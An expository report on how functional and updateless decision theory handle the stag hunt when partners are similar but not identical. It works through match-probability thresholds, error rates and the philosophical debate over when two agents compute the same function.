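# Logical correlation between non-identical agents in functional and updateless decision theory

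## The stag hunt, the decision theories and the case of exact copies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything that affects the outcome, including what other agents will do. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory are two closely related proposals in this field. An agent that follows either one chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including outside the agent. Two such agents that run the same procedure on the same information can therefore each count on the other to make the same choice without communicating.

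That reasoning is most convincing when the agents are exact copies, but most partners are not. Two programs are logically correlated when one's output is evidence about the other's, whether or not they compute the same function. It is an open question how much of this correlation remains when two people or programs think similarly but not identically. The stag hunt, a small game about trust, is useful for studying this question because a single probability determines what an agent should do.

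### The game and its threshold

The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and a passing hare tempts each to leave. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduced the story to two players and gave it the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
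| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by switching alone. Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it gives both players more than joint hare. Joint hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that means hare is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Such a player expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

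John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the game theorists who defined both terms, proposed in 1988 that rational players should settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi withdrew the proposal in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. So ordinary game theory does not guarantee that two fully rational hunters will go after the stag. As Skyrms puts it, they need "a measure of trust", and rational choice theory as usually conceived does not explain where that trust would come from.

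Let the match probability, q, be the probability that the partner hunts stag given that the agent does. Hunting stag yields 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4q. Hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is therefore the better choice when 4q > 3, that is, when q exceeds 3/4.

The figure 3/4 comes from these payoffs and not from stag hunts in general. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, study a version in which a joint task pays T to each partner if both choose it and M to a partner who chooses it alone, while a safe individual task pays I, with T > I > M. The same algebra gives a threshold of (I − M)/(T − M). If the payoff for a joint stag alone rose from 4 to 6, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and any further rise would make stag risk dominant as well. How closely an agent must resemble its partner before stag makes sense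 therefore depends partly on that payoff. In the paper's game, players can invest beforehand to raise T. More than 600 laboratory subjects played it, and they invested more when each investment raised T by more, although some still fell back on the safe task.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The older decision theories differ over which probability to use for q. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still names the causal and evidential schools as the two most influential.

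A causal decision theorist compares acts by what they cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the method using Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the node for its own act, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to "stag" or "hare", and recomputes only what lies downstream. A partner in another room is not downstream, so the agent uses the same probability p of a stag-hunting partner for both acts and compares 4p for stag with 3 for hare. Resemblance between the two agents can affect p beforehand, but the agent does not treat the partner's choice as changing with its own.

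An evidential decision theorist instead asks which act would be the best news. To evaluate hunting stag, the agent sets q to the probability that its partner hunts stag given that it does so itself. If the partner usually chooses alike, q is high. But this method counts every correlation, including those that no choice could influence. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with a blackmail letter. An honest and accurate predictor sends the letter only if either the agent's house has no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. An evidential agent holding the letter pays, because paying would prove that there are no termites. But paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

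### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted a decision rule that takes account of the correlation between twins but not the one between payments and termites. They treat an agent as computing a decision function, a mathematical function that maps beliefs, goals and observations to an action. The agent chooses this function's output. As MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* summarizes it, the agent looks for the output with the best effects across all instances of the algorithm.

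The formal version needs three inputs. P is a probability distribution that holds the agent's beliefs, including a variable V for how much it values the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. The model contains a node named FDT(P, G, x), which stands for the output of the decision function on precisely those inputs. For each available act a, the agent sets that node to a, follows the arrows out of it to everything that depends on it, and computes the expected value of V. It then performs the act with the highest result:

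FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

The "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node by intervention. The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice, as the agent's action on the left and only as the name of a variable on the right, so the definition is not circular. An agent can have a name for its own output before it knows what the output is, and Stephen Kleene proved that programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

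The functional formula differs from the causal formula in two ways. First, a causal agent intervenes on its physical act, while a functional agent intervenes on the output of a function that may determine several physical acts. Second, a causal agent that sees x updates its beliefs on x, while a functional agent that sees x intervenes on the node for x and would have intervened on a different node if it had seen y.

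This is the causal variant of the theory, which changes the function's output and whatever lies downstream of it, and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some of their colleagues hope for a conditional variant, in which the agent conditions on its function's output as evidence. They did not adopt it because they had no definition of probability conditional on a logically false statement. The choice of variant makes no difference with exact copies, but it can with partners that are merely similar, because a correlated partner need not be downstream of the output of the agent's function.

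### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai had proposed something close to this in 2009, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is a program S that receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data. It has a list of programs that might describe the world, and preferences over how they run. It looks for the places where those programs call S on X, and returns the output that makes them run best, on average, by its preferences.

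The agent never updates its probabilities on X in the usual way, and one of Dai's examples shows the effect. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent must decide whether to pay $100. On tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and the predictor never errs, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse has $100 either way. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because it then expects only a loss from paying. Dai's agent pays, because it still gives the tails branch its original weight.

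Later statements put the idea in terms of policies. A policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, and the Alignment Forum's page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best such mapping across a probability distribution over all world-histories. The agent selects the policy by its prior, the beliefs it held before any observation, and only then looks up what the policy prescribes for the observation it has received. (Dai's program of 2009 still picked one output for one input; an algorithm that optimises a whole policy followed in 2010.)

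Soares and Fallenstein divide updateless decision theory into two ideas, policy selection and what they call logical counterfactuals, which means changing the output of the algorithm and not merely the movement of one body. Functional decision theory centres on logical counterfactuals, but Yudkowsky and Soares would include policy selection too. They say in two footnotes that their preferred formulation iterates over policies, and that they wrote the paper in terms of single actions for ease of exposition. They justify this by saying that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. A stag hunt has several agents, so the simplification is riskier there than in most of their examples, but it causes no problem as long as both hunters observe the same thing.

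### What depends on the function

All of this depends on the arrows that lead out of the function's node, which represent subjunctive dependence. Physical systems are subjunctively dependent when the same function determines their behaviour, so that all of them would behave differently if its output were different. Levinstein and Soares (2020) add in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the implementations agree for logical reasons, not causal ones.

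Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe compute 6288 + 1048, and both display 7336. Neither display causes the other. The match doesn't depend on a common cause in the history of arithmetic, since it would be just as reliable if one calculator had been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her writing depends causally on the display, because she would have written something different had the display been different. They count this as subjunctive dependence too, with causal dependence as a special case. But if the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the scribe bought a green calculator. The colours are only correlated, and a functional agent ignores such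 correlations, as it ignores the one between paying the blackmailer and having no termites.

The possibility of a fault, such as a cosmic ray striking one of the calculators, weakens the relation but doesn't remove it, so one display is still very good evidence about the other. The paper treats a predictor with an imperfect model of the agent the same way, so it already allows for dependence between systems that are not copies. Dai's post goes further and holds that the agent's choice has consequences for any program that calls a different subroutine with the same outputs as S, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai left the task of working out those consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module.

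The difficulty is that the agent has to consider what would happen if its function returned something else. If the function returns stag on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as the sum comes to 7336. A conditional that begins "If this function had returned hare" is then a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part is logically impossible. Classical logic doesn't help, because a contradiction implies everything. It lets us derive "If this function had returned hare, the agent would have received 3", but also the same sentence with 100 in place of 3. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Logicians are still working on one, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

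Yudkowsky and Soares found that the agent cannot avoid the counterpossible by supposing that it had a different function, which is possible, instead of supposing that its function gave a different output. If the agent imagines that only it has the new function, its copy still has the old one and the link between them is gone. To keep the link, the agent must imagine that everything that runs or predicts the old function behaves as though the old function had changed, which is the same counterpossible.

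They reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false, and an agent needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, those about its own output. The comparison with mathematicians seems weak, because a mathematician who explores an unproved conjecture does not know whether it is false, whereas an agent that is almost sure it will hunt stag must still put a value on hunting hare. Nate Soares makes a better point in the exchange that MIRI published. Any deterministic agent performs only one of the acts it considers, so every theory of choice has it reason about things that cannot happen, and the dispute is over which impossibilities to imagine. That is fair, but functional decision theory still lacks a method that causal decision theory has. As Yudkowsky and Soares concede, Pearl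 showed how to recover a causal graph from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for a graph of logical dependence. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they describe how to find it as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

### Two exact copies

For exact copies, one can draw the graph by hand. Suppose two hunters have the same decision function, beliefs and observation, and both know this. A single node, FDT(P, G, x), has an arrow to each hunter's act. If the node is set to stag, both hunt stag and get 4 each, and if it is set to hare, both hunt hare and get 3 each. The agent does not consider outcomes in which only one hunter hunts stag, because they would require one function to give two outputs on the same input. It therefore compares 4 with 3 and hunts stag. In terms of the threshold, q is 1.

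Updateless theory gives the same result by the same arithmetic, because a policy is just an action when there is only one possible observation. Randomising would not help. If the function's output were to hunt stag with probability s, and each copy randomised independently, the expected payoff would be 4s² + 3(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1.

An evidential agent also hunts stag with its copy, unless it has already given that act probability zero, since conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. A causal agent can hunt stag with its copy too, but causal decision theory does not guarantee it, because the better act depends on what the agent expects to do. If it expects to hunt stag, it expects its copy to do so too, so p is close to 1 and stag is better. If it expects to hunt hare, p is close to 0 and hare is better. Either expectation is therefore self-confirming. If the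 agent starts with even odds on the copy's choice, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare a payoff of 3, so both the agent and its copy hunt hare.

### Why the stag hunt is not the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the literature on copies uses the prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates with fixed probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Defection is better by 1 for every value of p, so it dominates. A causal agent therefore defects however much it trusts the other player, even if that player is its own copy, and any case for cooperation has to rest on dependence between the players' choices.

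Many philosophers think this dependence cannot justify that conclusion. The parallel dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a further $1,000 behind. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* restates the orthodox position that, when the boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, even though those who irrationally take one nearly always leave richer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer in a prisoner's dilemma between two employees who know little about how the other decides, and on the question of whether to vote in a large election.

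Much of that disagreement disappears in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is not a dominated strategy. An agent that sees no dependence between its choice and its partner's will still hunt stag if it is more than 75% confident that its partner will. A causal decision theorist does not object to both agents hunting stag and disputes only what can justify that confidence.

The arithmetic is also simpler in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent has to know how its partner would respond to each of its acts. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a partner who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which makes cooperation worth 1.6 and defection 1.4. In the stag hunt, hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so the agent only needs to know how the partner would respond to stag. With the same 80% partner, stag is worth 3.2.

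A successful stag hunt is poor evidence of dependence between the players' decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what is in effect a ten-player stag hunt, in which each agent may spend $1,000 to vote and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. They write that causal agents will stay at home unless they are already convinced that the other nine will vote. But the prize is so large that a causal agent should vote as soon as it gives the other nine a joint chance above 1 in 1,000, and nine independent voters reach that if each votes with probability 0.47. Functional agents can coordinate more reliably, since they can reason that the whole group will decide alike, but they hardly need that reasoning at these stakes.

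### Partners who may or may not be copies

To see what dependence contributes, one has to separate it from plain confidence. Suppose that with probability r the partner runs the agent's own function on the same input, and that otherwise the partner hunts stag with some fixed probability p, whatever the agent does. If the agent hunts stag, the partner is certain to join in the first case and joins with probability p in the second:

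q = r + (1 − r)p

For q to exceed 3/4, r must be greater than (3/4 − p)/(1 − p). If the partner's probability of hunting stag is p = 0.6, which is below the 3/4 threshold, then r must exceed 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

| p, chance of stag from a partner with another function | r must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| above 0.75 | no dependence needed |

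With p = 0.6 and r = 0.4, q is 0.76 and the expected payoff from hunting stag is 3.04, so a functional agent narrowly prefers stag. A causal agent with the same beliefs, and even odds on what its own function will return, puts the partner's chance of hunting stag at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. Its expected payoff from stag is then 2.24, so it hunts hare. The two agents agree on every fact about the partner, but they choose differently because the functional agent treats the term weighted by 0.4 as depending on its own choice.

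The formula is accurate only if r is. A partner who merely tends to agree with the agent, as most sensible hunters might, should be counted in p, and an agent that also counts such a partner in r will overestimate its chances. The value of r also depends on what counts as running the same function, which must be decided before the formula is applied.

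## Different machines that compute the same function

Two calculators can differ in every part and still agree on 6288 + 1048, and Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to decisions. Two species that never met could each develop and adopt the same decision theory. Their choices would then depend on the same function, despite their having no shared history. So an agent made of neurons and one made of silicon could in principle rely on each other as copies do, but merely being the same colour would not be enough.

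The arithmetic case seems clear because everyone agrees on what a calculator is for. It is much harder to say what function a hunter computes, or whether a second hunter computes the same one.

### Ten voters

The paper's closest example to a stag hunt between separate agents has ten voters, who each pay $1,000 to vote and receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. It is an equilibrium for everyone to vote, since anyone who dropped out would give up a net gain of $999,000. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to abstain, since a lone voter would lose $1,000.

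If the other nine agents vote independently, each with probability p, voting is worthwhile when p⁹ > 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents using functional decision theory don't need to estimate p, because their ten decisions are "not subjunctively independent". In effect, each agent compares the outcome if all ten vote with the outcome if none do.

More realistically, only some members of the group share the function. If m of the other nine vote independently and the rest compute the agent's own function on the same inputs, the condition becomes pᵐ > 0.001. With the payoffs of the two-player stag hunt (4 if everyone hunts stag, 0 for a stag hunter if anyone does not, 3 for hunting hare), it becomes pᵐ > 3/4.

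| Independent members among the other nine | p must exceed, at the voters' stakes | p must exceed, at the stag hunt's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 0 | no condition | no condition |

The shared function matters far more at the stakes of the stag hunt than at those of the voters, but a single player who doesn't compute that function restores the two-player threshold.

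### What the voters have to share

On a literal reading of the formula, agents can follow the same theory without their decisions being linked, because the node that an agent sets, FDT(P, G, x), is specific to its own beliefs, P. Ten voters who each remember a different breakfast have different beliefs, and so they have ten different nodes. A voter who sets her own node changes her own vote, and she changes the other votes only if her graph contains arrows to them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states that if the agent's action is the only variable that depends on its decision function, functional decision theory behaves just like causal decision theory.

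The obvious fix is to ignore the breakfasts and treat each voter as computing a smaller function whose only inputs are the cost, the prize and the number of voters. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have something like this in mind. In another of their examples, an agent decides each week whether to go to the gym. She should expect her later decisions to match today's if "there are no relevant differences" between them, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to tell whether a difference is relevant.

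Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, raises a question in *On Functional Decision Theory* that shows how hard such a test would be to write. On his reading, the agent supposes that the theory recommends a certain act to everyone who faces a certain problem. The question is what the agent should then assume about the theory's output in a different problem. Suppose two voters have different bus fares, so that one pays $1,000 to vote and the other $1,010. If the outputs for their two problems can vary separately, the voters are independent. If the outputs vary together, Schwarz points out, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because a different act does well in a different problem. Presumably the choice of a voter who pays $1,010 is linked to the choice of one who pays $1,000, and the choice of one who pays $900,000 is not, but nobody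 has said where the link stops.

Schwarz also gives an example in which a generous standard can leave an agent worse off. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Had the theory recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children, and his life is worse than that of an agent who follows causal decision theory. A commenter objected that the same story must hold for the father, the grandfather and so on, which eventually leads to a contradiction. Schwarz replied that he meant the links to be only probable, in which case no contradiction follows.

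A defender could reply instead that father and son had different beliefs and so computed different functions. I think this reply is correct if we take the formula literally, but it has a serious drawback.

The ten voters also have different beliefs, so anyone who makes this argument must explain why the differences between father and son are relevant when those between two voters are not.

### Whether any fact settles the function

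The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. The foreign machine may compute the negative of each sum, or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two machines compute the same thing in different notation. The physical facts about the machines fit both descriptions. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and he expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are similar.

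An agent may also find too many instances of its function. On most accounts, a physical process computes a function if some mapping matches its physical states to the steps of the computation, and many such mappings exist. If part of the US economy happened to map onto the agent's function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about the metaphysics of computation and speak of a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition. Saying instead that the decision-makers depend on each other doesn't answer MacAskill, because his argument applies equally to the question of when they depend on each other.

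A commenter on MacAskill's post gave a better answer. The two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other, and the problem determines which correspondence matters. A simulation that gives its answer in French is still a simulation of the agent's choice. This seems right for the outputs of hunters. If one robot goes after the deer when its controller emits a 1, and another does so when its controller emits a 0, the payoffs determine that the first robot's 1 corresponds to the second robot's 0.

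Any two machines that hunt stag on a given input agree on that input, even if one is just a battery wired to the "stag" motor. Whether they compute the same function depends on what they would do on other inputs. The payoffs don't determine which inputs to compare or in how much detail, so someone has to choose. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* represents a decision algorithm as a function that assigns an expected value to each option in each situation. By that standard, a hunter who values stag at 3.2 and one who values it at 3.6 have different algorithms, although both hunt stag. Kocurek sets aside a still finer standard, on which two algorithms can differ even if they give the same outputs on every input.

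Abram Demski, who works on updateless theory, replied to MacAskill that a Bayesian already accepts some indeterminacy, since the probabilities that describe a problem are subjective. He suggested that the facts about what would follow from a different output may be subjective too. He also said he needs facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms suffer. He conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less, and called the problem of unwanted instances a main obstacle to a satisfying account. The subjective view also suits a lone agent better than a pair of hunters, because if one hunter regards the other as an instance of the same function and the other disagrees, the first may hunt stag alone and get 0.

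### Where dependence shades into correlation

When a partner shares only part of the agent's reasoning, it is unclear whether the two are logically correlated. MacAskill discusses this using Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards agents it expects to take only one box. Most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or it might have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. An agent following functional decision theory should apparently treat such links as mere correlation and take both boxes, although a large part of the theory's motivation was to justify taking one.

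He then imagines a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and makes the process more like a predictor in small steps. At some step it must begin to count as a predictor, so a tiny physical change reverses the recommendation.

Several commenters replied that abrupt changes are normal. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch when one price rises by a penny. But the traveller switches when the hotels are about equally good, so a mistake there loses almost nothing. In MacAskill's sequence, the value of an option itself jumps, so drawing the line in the wrong place can lose much more. Suppose the agent's partner in a stag hunt is a mechanism that hunts stag half the time overall and has matched the agent's choice 95% of the time. If it counts as a mere mechanism, the causal variant gives stag a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If it counts as computing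 the agent's function, apart from occasional faults, the value is 3.8.

The objection would be much weaker if dependence came in degrees, because q could then rise gradually through 3/4, where both acts are worth 3. One commenter derived degrees of dependence from uncertainty by letting the agent assign a probability to facing a real predictor. In the stag hunt, r expresses uncertainty in the same way, as the probability that a partner runs the agent's own function. Such probabilities help an agent who lacks information about its partner. But in MacAskill's sequence, the agent may know every physical detail and still not know whether the partner counts as running the same function.

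Demski instead located degrees of correlation in the population. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, which is part of why a certain Scottish agent takes two boxes. If that agent had chosen otherwise, those 10% might have too, which may or may not be enough to change what the predictor expects of Scots. In the stag hunt, this means setting r to 0.1. If the remaining partners hunt stag with probability 0.7, then q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, and stag is worth 2.92, slightly less than hare.

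Demski's is the only reply to MacAskill that really deals with partial overlap. But a childhood story is a common cause, much like those that agents using functional decision theory are supposed to ignore, and Demski gives no rule for telling when it has become part of the function. He is also willing to accept that some weak predictors give no reason to take one box.

### Attempts at a theory of similarity

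Levinstein and Soares write that a full specification of functional decision theory needs both an account of logically impossible suppositions and "a notion of similarity between algorithms", and they leave both to future work. Their discussion of twins shows why the notion of similarity matters. The agent reasons that her twin will match her because the twin runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. A few paragraphs later, they say that she controls the output of her twin's algorithm because the two algorithms are the same. This argument relies on the algorithms being identical, and it doesn't show how much control she has if they are only approximately the same.

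In an exchange that MIRI published, an anonymous correspondent asked Soares about this and proposed a model in which each agent's action is random, but the agents share some parameters of the process that generates it. The parameters may also depend on private information that each agent has gained since their algorithms diverged, and then each must estimate what the other has learned. Soares thought the model was general enough, provided the process could be any probabilistic program.

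The model can describe partners who partly overlap, but it does not determine how an agent should act toward them. Suppose two hunters share a parameter that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and each then independently hunts stag with that probability.

- If the agent treats its own act as evidence about the parameter, q is 0.82 and stag is worth 3.28, so it hunts stag.
- If the agent takes itself to be setting only its own draw, its partner's chance of hunting stag stays at 0.5. Stag is worth 2, so it hunts hare.
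- If the agent takes itself to be setting the shared parameter, 0.9 yields 3.54 on average and 0.1 yields 2.74, so it chooses 0.9 and will probably hunt stag.

The statistics are identical throughout, and the advice depends on what the agent thinks it controls.

Soares also pointed out that two agents who model each other can fall into an endless loop. MIRI's solution uses reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. These guarantee that stable beliefs exist, and in ordinary games the stable beliefs correspond to Nash equilibria. The two-player stag hunt has three Nash equilibria (both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4), so the oracles don't select stag. Soares noted that the construction uses causal decision theory because nobody had a general algorithm for working out what would follow if a function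 returned a different output from its actual one.

Kocurek tries to avoid the impossible supposition. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one fixed function, or to whichever function the agent would be using. On the second reading, "if my algorithm recommended hare" describes an ordinary possibility, because the agent might have used another algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who do not know what algorithm they follow. An agent that can read its own source code may still have to evaluate the counterpossible. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

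This works well for predictors, because a good predictor tracks whatever algorithm the agent has. Kocurek's test cases involve predictors or a brain lesion, not a separately built twin. Such a twin brings back the earlier problem, because giving one hunter a different function leaves the other's unchanged. Two robots from the same factory might still be linked, since a different program in one suggests a different program in the whole batch. But that link depends on a shared history, and the calculators were supposed to be linked without one.

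The more recent debate has not filled this gap. In the dispute over *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), a defender argues that functional decision theory wins in "fair" problems, which do not punish an agent simply for holding it. A stag hunt can be fair in this sense and still leave open whether the partner computes the same function. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the two sides as at an impasse and proposes understanding the theory in terms of commitment. This may explain why an agent should keep to a plan, but a commitment binds only the agent that makes it, and the hunter needs to know what a stranger will do.

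### Algorithms that merely behave alike

Soares (2022), in *Notes on Can you control the past*, holds that if an agent's algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really the agent. A commenter asked about a partner that instead runs "AlienDT", a completely different algorithm. The agent knows only that AlienDT gives the same output as the agent's own algorithm with probability 0.9. The commenter thought that the agent should obviously cooperate with this partner in a prisoner's dilemma, but could not see how a theory based on logical dependence would reach that conclusion.

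A defender answered that the details of the partner's algorithm do not matter, which is why the theory is called functional and not algorithmic. Alice should cooperate if she can verify that Bob will do whatever she does, or if she is confident of it for some other reason. The commenter was not satisfied, because every decision theory tells Alice to consider how Bob would behave if she did one thing or another, and the dispute is about what "would" means. Two unrelated algorithms that happen to be correlated do not seem to be subjunctively dependent as the published papers define the term.

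The commenter's argument seems stronger. If Bob reads Alice's program and responds to it, he depends on her because her program is one of his inputs. But the alien in the original question has read nothing, so the answer addresses an easier case instead of the hard one.

In a stag hunt, a 90% rate of agreement doesn't establish whether the hunters' choices are dependent or how much hunting stag is worth. Two hunters who choose independently, each hunting stag 95% of the time, agree in 90.5% of cases, and hunting stag is worth 3.8. If they instead each hunt hare 95% of the time, still independently, they agree equally often, but hunting stag is worth 0.2. The agent needs to know q, the chance that the alien hunts stag given that the agent does.

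Even when q is 0.9, the two variants of the theory treat the game differently. Under the conditional variant, the agent hunts stag, for an expected payoff of 3.6, as long as nothing else it knows explains the correlation away. The causal variant requires an arrow from the agent's function to the alien's act, and correlation alone does not provide one. One could try to create the arrow by defining a function that covers only the inputs on which the two algorithms agree, but the agent could not use it without first knowing whether this stag hunt is one of those inputs.

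## Two imperfect versions of the same decision theory

An alien algorithm that happens to agree with the agent's own is an extreme case. Most possible partners are more similar to the agent. For example, two engineers might each try to build a machine that follows functional decision theory, and end up with machines that only approximate the function the theory describes and deviate from it in different ways.

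Kollin (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that two machines running imperfect versions of functional decision theory would defect against each other if they followed the causal variant of the theory, but could cooperate if they followed the conditional variant. If that is right, sharing a decision theory is not enough to produce the coordination that makes the theory attractive.

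### One ideal, two approximations

In Kollin's formulation, each variant picks a policy π. Let F be the output of the agent's own function and U(o) the utility of outcome o. The sums run over all possible outcomes.

Causal variant: choose the π that maximises Σ U(o) × P( F = π □→ o )

Conditional variant: choose the π that maximises Σ U(o) × P( o | F = π )

The box-arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be true". Kollin models this conditional with Pearl's "do" operation. The vertical bar stands for ordinary conditional probability.

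With exact copies, a single node has an arrow to each agent's act. Kollin treats that node as an enormous table that lists, for every possible situation, the action the theory prescribes. Logically, the table is one long statement whose entries are joined by "and". No real agent can compute the whole table. Real agents take shortcuts, such as estimating expected values by random sampling or using rough rules when a planning problem is too large. Two agents will probably take different shortcuts, so their tables will differ somewhere. Because the tables are then different statements, the graph needs a separate node for each.

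The new graph has the ideal theory at the top. Arrows run from it to each agent's approximation, from each approximation to that agent's act, and from both acts to the payoffs. No arrow connects the two approximations.

Suppose the first agent follows the causal variant and sets its approximation to "stag". The intervention cuts the arrow from the ideal theory to that approximation, so the ideal theory and the partner's approximation don't change. If the agent instead conditions on its approximation having returned "stag", it learns something about the ideal theory and therefore about its partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, the causal variant therefore defects, since defection is better whatever the partner does, while the conditional variant cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough.

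Kollin assumes that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability, which might depend on its computing power, and that the two agents' errors are independent once the ideal recommendation is fixed. Kollin also assumes that the approximations are downstream of the ideal, but admits to having no great argument for this beyond the thought that an approximation is naturally seen as the ideal with something done to it, such as added noise. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent that estimates values by sampling never consults the ideal theory's answer. But the main argument doesn't need it, because without the arrows from the ideal, the two approximations would still be separate nodes and could still be correlated.

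Kollin uses an analogy to explain why cooperation between exact copies is unimpressive. Suppose a causal decision theorist believes that anything physically identical to her, apart from its location, is her. She can cooperate with a perfect copy in another room, because on her view only one person is choosing. If someone paints one of the rooms a different colour, she no longer counts the copy as herself, and the cooperation ends. Few people would count this as a success for causal decision theory. Kollin thinks that the causal variant's success with exact copies is of the same kind, although identity is somewhat easier to achieve there, because agents can run the same algorithm despite differences in hardware or paint.

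### Error rates in the stag hunt

Kollin gives no numbers and does not discuss the stag hunt, so the calculations below are this report's own. Suppose the ideal theory recommends the same act to both hunters. Before working out which act that is, the agent assigns probability s to stag. Each hunter independently departs from the recommendation with probability e.

A hunter goes after the stag either because the ideal theory says stag and the hunter makes no error, or because it says hare and the hunter makes one. The probability of this is the same for both hunters:

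p = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

The probability that both hunt stag is s(1 − e)² + (1 − s)e². Dividing the second expression by the first gives the match probability:

q = [ s(1 − e)² + (1 − s)e² ] / [ s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e ]

The conditional variant values stag at 4q, while the causal variant holds the partner's node fixed and values stag at 4p. The hare is worth 3. With s = 0.5 and e = 0.1, p is 0.5 and both agents hunt stag with probability 0.41, so q is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The conditional variant therefore values stag at 3.28 and hunts it, while the causal variant values stag at 2 and takes the hare.

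| s, chance that the ideal says stag | e, error rate | Value of stag, causal variant | Value of stag, conditional variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.64 | 3.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.28 | 3.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.96 | 3.14 |

Conditioning can compensate for only a limited amount of error. When s is 0.5, the formula for q reduces to 1 − 2e + 2e², which falls to 3/4 when e is about 0.15. Two hunters who each get the theory wrong one time in six should therefore both take the hare, even under the conditional variant.

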